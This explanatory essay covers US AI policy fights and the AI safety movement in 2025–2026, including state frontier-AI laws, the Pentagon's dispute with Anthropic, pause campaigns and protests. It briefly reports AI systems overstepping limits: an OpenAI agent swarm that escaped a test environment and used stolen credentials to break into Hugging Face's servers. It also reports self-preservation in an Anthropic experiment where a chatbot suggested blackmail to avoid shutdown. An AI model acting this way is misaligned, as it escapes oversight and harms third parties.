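Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". A president cannot cancel a state law, so the order worked indirectly. The attorney general would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department would list the laws it considered onerous, and states with laws on the list could lose money left over from the broadband programme. The federal regulators of communications and trade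 would look for ways to override state rules with their existing powers. Trump's advisers would also draft a law for Congress.

a16z had long asked for a single federal rulebook, as businesses that operate in many states often do. *Effective Accelerationism Has Joined the Culture War*, by arcanistzed, a blogger who fears AI, called the order "a declaration of war on AI safety" and blamed e/acc for it, which overstates the influence of Verdon's movement. The order also shows that the White House had learned from July, because the law it asked for would leave alone state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and state governments' own purchases. Those exemptions did not apply to the lawsuits.

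In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its proposals for that law, which combined preemption with measures for children, creators and communities near data centres. Administration officials also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency, according to an Axios report cited in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. (The column discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic.) By May, Platformer was describing preemption as even less likely to pass than before.

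Business groups also changed their requests. In March 2025 a16z asked Washington to regulate harms and leave model development alone. Its later nine-point plan, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, includes a national transparency standard for models and protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks. The firm still wants the federal government to lead on AI development and states to police only harmful uses within their borders.

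### What California, New York and Illinois passed

While Washington argued about stopping them, three large states passed versions of SB 1047.

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report shaped SB 53, also written by Scott Wiener, which Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, by Assembly member Alex Bores, that June. The original version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, days after Trump's order, but only after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

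| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
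| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of computing | $1 million | $1 million |

Both laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. SB 53 also kept the whistleblower protections from Wiener's vetoed bill, SB 1047. Tran counts SB 53's plan for a public computing cluster as a concession to accelerationists, although SB 1047 had included one too.

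The largest change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is in what a company can be punished for. Under SB 1047, a developer that published an honest plan and then released a dangerous model anyway would have broken the law. SB 53 mainly requires the developer to publish a plan, follow it and tell the truth about it. If the plan is weak, the state's main recourse is to embarrass the company publicly. This approach is much cheaper for companies, and it helped SB 53 win over some former opponents. Tran notes that Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and later worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, praised the new law as more balanced and technically realistic. Anthropic endorsed it, while other large companies opposed it.

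The RAISE Act drew more hostility from a16z. Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, discussed the bill on The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* and explained the firm's principle that the law should govern harmful uses and leave research and development alone. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act instead regulates developers before any misuse occurs.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which resembles the other two state laws but brings back the outside audit. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Two years after Newsom's veto, one of the provisions companies had fought hardest was law in another state, although the duty not to release a dangerous model had not returned.

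### Sacks against Anthropic

Anthropic had opposed the moratorium and supported SB 53, which Sacks took as proof of a scheme. In October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay that described advanced AI as a "real and mysterious creature" and admitted he was afraid of it. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. He has also spoken of a "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer.

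Amodei answered a week later that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers. He added that SB 53 exempted smaller developers. He preferred a federal standard to state laws but didn't think the country should wait ten years for one. He also pointed out that Anthropic had praised most of the Action Plan and worked with the Defense Department.

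Amodei had the stronger argument on SB 53 because of that exemption. Sacks's claim about influence has more merit. Anthropic and donors close to it paid for much of the campaign for state laws, and a company that already publishes safety plans loses little when the law makes its competitors do the same. Anthropic therefore has an interest in such laws, but a smaller one than "capture" implies. Anthropic was also not "principally responsible" for what the states did, since most state AI bills concerned subjects such as deepfakes, children and hiring. Sacks continued his attacks after he left the White House. In August 2026 Fortune quoted him as saying that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

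### The Pentagon calls Anthropic a supply-chain risk

A more serious fight began over a military contract. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful use" without exceptions. When Anthropic refused to change its terms, Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. The government had previously used that label only for firms it linked to foreign adversaries. A company with the label can lose business from military contractors as well as from the military.

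The Pentagon argued that elected governments and their generals, not a supplier, should decide how a democracy fights its wars, and that a commander can't have software that might refuse an order on the manufacturer's principles. Anthropic replied that today's models are not reliable enough to choose targets without a human, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do. The Pentagon could have met its concern by buying from another supplier, but the designation also punished Anthropic in its dealings with others.

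Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws, and the results conflict. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any company that updates its models has that ability, so the reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. In October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

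The designation was a strange step for an accelerationist government. Andreessen and Horowitz had complained in 2024 that regulators used "brute force investigations, prosecutions, intimidation, and threats" against new industries. Supporters of the designation could say that national security is different, but people who want to regulate AI make the same argument about biological weapons.

### Sacks leaves and the White House gets worried

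Sacks stepped down on 26 March 2026. He told Bloomberg Television that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, Reuters reported. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, explains that such employees may work for only 130 days, and that Sacks had not served his consecutively. But a column that first appeared in The Verge, *How David Sacks crashed and burned in the White House* (2026), states that he "was pushed out". Sacks became co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology.

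The limit was real, but it doesn't settle why Sacks left. It applies to any period of 365 days, and he had been in the job for fourteen months, so Trump could probably have kept him on or given him an ordinary post. Trump had reasons not to. The *New York Times* had reported in November that Sacks's policies helped his own investments and his friends', though Sacks denied having conflicts of interest. emptywheel's *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win* (2025) quotes Bannon's comment in the *Times* article that "the tech bros are out of control". Preemption had also failed twice in Congress, and earlier in March Sacks had publicly urged Trump to "declare victory and get out" of the war with Iran. None of this proves that anyone forced him out, and Trump did give him another role.

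In April, less than two weeks after Sacks's departure, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The announcement did more than any other event to change the administration's policy. Officials who had mocked AI safety became alarmed. According to Platformer, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, and discussed an executive order that might create a formal government review of new models before release. In early May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. CAISI had been called the AI Safety Institute until the previous June, when commerce secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and said that its standards would no longer limit innovators.

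Some officials were still working to remove Anthropic's products from government while others tried to get Mythos for their agencies. Critics also worried that an administration with strong views on "woke" AI might use a review to censor models or extract favours. Accelerationists had always predicted much the same of government oversight. Technology billionaires still had influence after Sacks left. Trump dropped a planned AI order in May after they appealed to him, Fortune reported, and the White House Accord that followed in September was voluntary.

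### Did the accelerationists defeat themselves?

That spring, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Failing the Future* that accelerationists were wasting their time in power. They had a friendly president and both houses of Congress, but had achieved what he called a draw, with neither a moratorium nor substantive regulation. Leicht wants AI to advance and thinks stalling will make the eventual rules worse.

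He argued that people who insist no law is necessary can't also help write one, so when a scandal or an election forces Congress to act, it will use somebody else's draft. Meanwhile, without basic rules, the most careless companies will cause harms that turn the public against all of them. He noted that capabilities like those of Mythos usually become widely available within about nine months. He also predicted that in the 2028 primaries, populists in both parties would attack moderates for taking technology money, and the moderates would have no record of protecting anyone. He thought the super PAC Leading the Future had made this worse by attacking Bores, whose policies many in the industry could accept.

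Leicht wants accelerationists to work out what a moderate candidate should say when a rival calls for a pause, and to pass a real bill in 2027, which he expects would include help for workers and some independent oversight of AI companies. He also wants them to spend their money on supporting moderates instead of punishing them. He saw a hopeful sign in an OpenAI policy blueprint that proposed light rules and large social programmes, though he suspected it might be a "fig leaf".

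A version of this criticism predates the administration. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that Andreessen had a powerful case that AI could save lives, but spoiled it by adding a list of enemies.

Accelerationists could reply that even a stalemate helps them, because they think AI is improving very fast and delay therefore matters a lot. Each year without rules lets companies build more, makes the economy more dependent on those companies, and perhaps proves the doomers wrong. They could add that early concessions might only have encouraged the other side to ask for more, as Illinois did when it added audits to a law modelled on California's.

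The history of preemption supports Leicht, though. Its backers first asked for ten years without state laws and offered nothing in return. They then asked for five years, with doubtful exemptions, and by 2026 were offering a national framework with protections for children. They made each new offer only after the last had failed, and by then their opponents had learned to work together. If they had proposed a federal transparency law in May 2025, when Amodei was asking for one, they might have split the safety groups from the populists. It is less certain that they could have won over the governors, who would have lost their powers either way.

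## 2023 to 2026: the AI risk community splits over labs, pauses and protest

Safety groups helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but they agreed on little except that AI was dangerous. Their oldest disagreement was over whether someone who thinks AI may kill everyone should work for a company that builds it.

### Did safety advocates start the race?

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, accused safety advocates of causing the very thing they feared. By insisting that superintelligence was possible and would be enormously powerful, he argued, they gave ambitious people the idea of building it. His evidence runs from one company to the next:

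- Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, met DeepMind's founder at one of its events and became the company's first investor.
- Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference in 2015, and helped found OpenAI months later.
- Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, received a seat on OpenAI's board in return for its 2017 grant.
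- Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, and his roommate, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which soon took $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX.
- From 2015 to 2022, effective altruists invited the heads of the laboratories to speak and recruit at their conferences.

Landau-Taylor says he foresaw this. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists why an awareness campaign would help, when it might inspire people to speed up the research. Both knew the objection and thought it plausible, but neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk.

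The claim that safety advocates caused the AI race can't be tested, and parts of it look weak. Shane Legg was already studying machine superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind, and could have looked for money elsewhere. The technical advances behind chatbots came mostly from outside the movement. Geoffrey Hinton and two students, one of them Sutskever, revived interest in neural networks with an image-recognition system in 2012, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was far less than the $1 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI in 2019. The advocates probably made the race start sooner, perhaps by years, and influenced which companies led it, but it would likely have happened without them.

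Landau-Taylor sees no good reason to expect AGI soon, so he criticizes the advocates for failing by their own standards. Some of them agree and have said they regret helping to launch the labs.

### The case for working inside a lab

Anthropic's founders reply with the old argument that careful people should build AI before careless people do. They add that a leading company can study the most capable models and set standards that competitors copy.

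In September 2023 Anthropic's first safety policy promised that the company would, if necessary, stop training more powerful models until its safeguards caught up. Within eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies modeled on it, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such a policy.

But competitors also influenced Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its promise to stop development on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would help nobody while other companies went ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports on its models' risks. It will delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the danger of catastrophe is significant.

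Anthropic can fairly say that an honest policy is better than a promise it would break, but the old promise was one of the main things that distinguished it from a company that was simply racing. The new condition is also a weak standard for the industry. Only one company can lead a race, so if every laboratory adopted it, all but the leader could carry on.

Some employees who left one AI company over safety continued the work at another. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI that year, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything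 that would hurt those companies much.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

An employee who stays at a company to keep it honest must be able to tell someone when things go wrong. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In July the company had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked the evaluator METR to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

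The three published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its new Astra model to a news site, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. Each also gave a separate account:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, but would not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
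- Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.
- Balesni said the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter states that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

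OpenAI replied that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose details.

Without those details, outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have found serious breaches that it has good reason not to describe. The three may also have broken a rule that the company enforced more strictly because of what they were working on. A similar dispute arose after OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. The company accused him of leaking, while he said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after checking it for sensitive material.

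Korbak, Balesni and Wang asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring outside safety auditors into the company. They did not tell their colleagues to quit, and their request makes sense only to people who think the inside strategy can work.

### Whether to demand a pause

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI. Nearly all the participants thought AI might cause a catastrophe, but many opposed a pause. Belrose wrote her essay for this debate, predicting that a pause would backfire. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, warned that the authority needed to enforce a pause worldwide could keep it going indefinitely.

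Supporters of a pause disagreed about its timing. Scott Alexander, a rationalist blogger who summarised the debate, described a "surgical" pause that would come only when models were advanced enough to teach researchers something useful about alignment, but not yet dangerous. A country can stop for only so long before its rivals catch up, so it shouldn't use up that time while models are still weak. But somebody has to recognise the right moment, and the companies will always have a reason to say it hasn't arrived.

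Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked on wild animal welfare, argued in the same debate that safety advocates had neglected the public. She now leads PauseAI US. The original PauseAI began in Utrecht under Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the Future of Life Institute is the group's largest single funder. Members dislike the label "anti-AI", and one described most of the group as techno-optimists.

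Landau-Taylor thinks a delay could make things worse even if the danger is real. In his view, American institutions have been getting less competent for decades, so the government would be less capable if superintelligence arrived in 2032 than if it arrived in 2027. He also expects officials who become convinced of AI's importance to develop it for the military instead of stopping it.

The argument about decline leaves out alignment research, which could improve during a pause even if Congress did not. Landau-Taylor complains that nobody can explain why going slower would mean more care, but progress in alignment research is one explanation. Belrose disputes whether research on paused models would be worth much. Landau-Taylor's forecast about the military has partly come true. The Pentagon fought Anthropic for unrestricted use of its model, but the government has mostly bought AI from companies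 and has not taken over their research.

### MIRI turns to advocacy and publishes a book

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, had spent most of two decades looking for a theory of how to build safe AI. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its new aim was to persuade governments to impose a worldwide halt on developing the most powerful systems.

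Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made that case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, that systems grown this way will end up with strange goals, and that a superintelligence pursuing such goals will kill people in the process. They call for a treaty to halt the research, and suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips cost a few hundred thousand dollars, so the rule would also cover companies much smaller than the largest ones.

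The book became a bestseller, but many safety researchers thought its conclusions were too certain. Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, recommended the book but disagreed with its confidence. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, was more critical. He objected that an AI whose goals differ somewhat from people's would not necessarily want to take over, and that the book neglected how much AIs of roughly human ability might help with alignment.

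This largely repeats Soares's earlier dispute with Belrose and Pope about whether experience with weaker systems will carry over to the first AI that can overpower humanity. If the critics are right that it will, a very long ban would also stop people from building some of the best tools for making AI safe.

The ban would have to last a very long time. Yudkowsky hopes people will first find ways to make humans intelligent enough to build superintelligence without a fatal mistake. Landau-Taylor estimates that an absurdly optimistic schedule would allow 25 years to invent the technology and another 25 for the enhanced children to grow up, and he thinks a century or more is more likely. He still prefers this plan to ordinary calls to buy time, because it would at least help if all its assumptions were true.

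### Lobbying, paid videos and blockades

ControlAI, a British group founded in 2023, shares much of MIRI's fear but works mainly through politicians and advertising. It flew a blimp over Britain's AI Safety Summit that year and later persuaded members of both houses of Parliament to sign a statement on extinction risk. It is an offshoot of a startup run by Connor Leahy, who co-founded EleutherAI, where Belrose worked. The group criticises the older safety organisations, and especially their main funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports this criticism and discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

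Campaigners have also begun to pay people who already have an audience. The videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as extinction.

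People who watch videos about AI risk are not necessarily persuaded by them, and neither is everyone who makes them. Hank Green, who runs the science channel SciShow, made a sponsored episode with ControlAI but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it silly that AI would kill us. The most frightening version of a story also tends to draw the most viewers online. Few people watched Drew Spartz's video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. After he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, citing a detail deep in the company's paper, it reached 10 million views. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, complains that money flowing to opposing AI camps has polarised policymakers and drawn attention away from civil rights.

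Stop AI chose civil disobedience. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 after PauseAI refused to let them break the law. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. On 22 February 2025, Stop AI's members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat in front of it. The police said they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but the protesters refused. A jury later convicted one of them, 68-year-old Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing and interfering with a business, among other offences, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*.

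In September 2025 three people went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic. Michaël Trazzi, outside Google DeepMind in London, asked only that the company promise to stop if the other labs did. The companies did not agree.

Stop AI also protested against other people who fear AI. One protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the chair of the trust that oversees Anthropic a murderer, and another shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio. Émile Torres, one of the fiercest critics of the AI safety movement, became one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters. Torres and Stop AI agree that companies should not build AGI.

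### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people there. Stop AI condemned his actions and said he had renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member. It also said it had warned the authorities and the companies. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing the following April. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and that its present leaders are committed to nonviolence.

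On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home and set an outside gate on fire. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempted murder and attempted arson, and said he had warned in writing of humanity's "impending extinction". He pleaded not guilty in May (Newsday, 2026). His lawyer said he was having a mental health crisis, did not want to hurt anyone and had publicly called for peaceful measures. He also faces federal charges.

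PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member of either group. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, including "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence. On Stop AI's forum, he had asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said it answered with a firm yes and that he then stopped posting.

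Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. The industry's own rhetoric may also contribute. Experts told Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation.

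Two cases, both involving people in apparent distress, can't show how much rhetoric matters. Weiss-Blatt's concern is still reasonable, because someone who believes everyone is about to die may think almost any act justified. Some safety organisations have acted on a similar concern. The Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman in 2025, then quickly parted with him after learning he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the danger. Yudkowsky's own plan gives no support to a lone attacker, because it depends on a treaty among governments, and attacking one executive would do nothing to bring that about.

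### Some decide that slowing down is wrong

Matthew Barnett, who in 2023 had warned against an endless pause, later joined the accelerationists. In April 2025 he, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, all formerly of Epoch AI, founded Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces where AI agents learn to do jobs, and its stated goal is to automate the whole economy. Open Philanthropy had been a major funder of Epoch, and some people in the AI risk community felt that money meant for safety had trained their opponents. The three also wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They profit if AI advances quickly, but Barnett's doubts about a pause predate the company.

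His case is about people now alive. He expects AI to speed up medicine and make billions of people richer, and he thinks predictions about the next billion years are too uncertain to justify giving that up. He also thinks Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" doesn't fit AI, because an asteroid might leave a dead planet, whereas AIs that killed humanity would presumably carry on and could settle space themselves. He considers eight billion deaths a terrible disaster, but one to weigh against the lives AI could save.

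Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay for a single point, because nearly a billion people might die in the meantime. That figure is high, since about 62 million people die each year, or 620 million in a decade, but his argument still holds. By the earlier calculation from Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day, a one-point cut in the risk justifies only about 13 months' delay for someone who counts only the living. Such a person should therefore accept a one-year pause that removes a tenth of the danger if they put the chance of extinction at 10%, but if they put it at 0.5%, they might reject the pause even if it made AI perfectly safe. So a worried person can accept Barnett's ethics, count only the living, and still want to stop.

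Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He points out that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safe because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Today's models have also become more reliable as companies improved them, and he sees no evidence that their good behaviour is an act.

The best rebuttal is Yudkowsky's old doubt about More's proactionary principle, that people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. Barnett makes this problem harder to avoid by arguing that the same qualities make AI systems both useful and dangerous. When someone suggested speeding up specialised medical AI while slowing general-purpose agents, he replied that medicine depends on the rest of the economy. Extra medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, he said, because they also needed industries such as large-scale helium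 liquefaction. He thinks only general agents can bring progress that broad.

His argument from experience is also a reason not to go too fast, because people need time to see what goes wrong with one generation of AI before companies release the next.

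## 2025 to 2026: transhumanists and opponents of technology form alliances

Yudkowsky wants governments to ban superintelligence, but he is still a transhumanist who hopes that people will live indefinitely and spread through space. From 2025, many of the AI risk community's new allies thought nobody should want either. They included Christian conservatives and Trump campaigners, and several used "transhumanist" as an accusation.

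Safety groups had practical reasons to seek allies outside their own circles. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors had spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI. A mass campaign therefore needed people who cared more about jobs, children or electricity bills, and it also needed conservatives because Republicans ran the White House and Congress.

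### Bannon and Allen's campaign

Joe Allen, a former concert rigger, spent five years discussing transhumanism on Steve Bannon's podcast *War Room*. He told Blaze Media that transhumanism is a quest to "go beyond the human" through science and technology. Most transhumanists would accept that definition, so his quarrel with them is about whether going beyond the human is good. In his book *Dark Aeon*, quoted in Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025), he calls transhumanism a "great merger of humankind with the Machine". He thinks Christians in particular should object, because transhumanists put human invention above God's creation.

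In June 2025 Salon quoted Bannon calling Amodei, Musk and Altman "horsemen of the apocalypse" who were building AI for money, for power and for "their own efforts for eternal life". Allen told Salon that Bannon did not mean "horsemen" literally but probably did mean it when he called transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit. Bannon also had political motives, since he and Musk were competing for influence over Trump.

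Allen never accepted that AI would bring collective ruin, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. He thought the doomers exaggerated, but found their warnings compelling enough to build a social movement on. He could therefore work with the safety researchers without agreeing with them about what AI was likely to do.

### The National Conservatism conference

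In September 2025 these ideas reached the National Conservatism conference in Washington, an annual meeting that had helped make J.D. Vance well known. Senator Josh Hawley told the audience that "the transhumanist ideal rejects the common man's worth" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5*, 2025). Transhumanists hope to overcome human limits, including mortality (Adams, *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People*, 2025). Hawley argued that replacing what people have in common "means replacing common people". Later that day Trump sat next to Mark Zuckerberg (WORLD, *The right’s looming war over AI*).

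Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, defended the industry and compared technology founders to America's Founding Fathers. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who also writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, took the microphone and told him that the AI industry was largely made up of "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists". Miller had urged a holy war against AI developers in his own talk, calling them "betrayers of our species". Another speaker, Michael Toscano, rejected the argument that America must build AI quickly to beat China, and suggested that conservatives learn from labour unions.

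Miller's insult also fits many of the people who first warned about AI. He writes in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference* that his excerpts from the conference caused controversy on LessWrong, including a debate with Oliver Habryka, who runs the site. Miller could reasonably say that he had reached an audience most safety researchers never meet. But talk of holy war makes it harder to win over engineers inside the laboratories, and is risky for a cause whose leaders keep telling followers to stay peaceful.

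### The October 2025 statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement that Bannon and a transhumanist could both sign. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", at least until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports doing so. An accompanying note welcomes other AI tools, which it says may bring great health and prosperity.

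The Future of Life Institute soon had almost 65,000 signatures, according to its newsletter. The signatories included Bengio, Hinton, Steve Wozniak and some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Futurism's *Steves Unite* also lists Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI.

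The ban's two conditions allowed people with such different views to sign. A transhumanist can see the ban as temporary, because researchers may one day learn to control superintelligence and the public may then want it. A religious opponent can expect the public never to agree, and even if both conditions were met, the wording doesn't require anyone to lift the ban. The six-month pause the institute requested in 2023 would have forced its supporters to discuss what should happen when it ended.

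The statement also doesn't specify who would enforce the ban, how to measure consensus, or at what point in training a system becomes a forbidden one. It was useful for showing how many different people wanted a halt, but a legislator would have had to write nearly all of the law.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 Max Tegmark invited about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, and none of them knew who else was coming. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes church leaders sitting beside union officials, and Trump supporters beside the progressives who had recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president. Tegmark had already tested this kind of gathering at a smaller meeting in Manhattan.

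The organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen that corporate interests usually dominated such events. In 2017 the institute had invited industry leaders to a conference in Asilomar, California, where Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed its principles for AI research. This time the guests approved every principle with at least 94% support.

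*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), released on 4 March, contains 33 principles under five headings. The more specific ones include:

- a ban on superintelligence, with the same two conditions as in October;
- an off switch for every powerful system, and no designs that can copy themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction;
- no AI monopolies, and no government bailouts for AI companies;
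- tests of chatbots before release, to find out whether they make users more suicidal or worsen mental illness;
- no legal personhood for AI, and no AI designed in such a way that it would deserve personhood;
- criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited products aimed at children.

More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed. Bannon, Beck and Rice signed again, alongside the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the private messaging app Signal. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, also signed.

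Allen described the declaration as "the product of painstaking consensus" among people who ranged from "reasonable techno-optimists" to "quasi-Luddites", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Some of America’s biggest ideological enemies just signed the same AI declaration*. Reaching that consensus depended partly on asking for less than full agreement. The introduction to Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* says that signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of America's largest union federation, used the same phrase in a separate statement, but also called for stronger collective bargaining and copyright protection, and did not accept that companies were bound to adopt AI.

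The drafters also left out subjects the guests would have fought over. The drafters wanted everyone to share in AI's benefits but didn't mention taxes, wages or public ownership. They wanted to protect children from manipulative chatbots but didn't explain how a company would find out which users were children. They took no position on whether developers should release open models.

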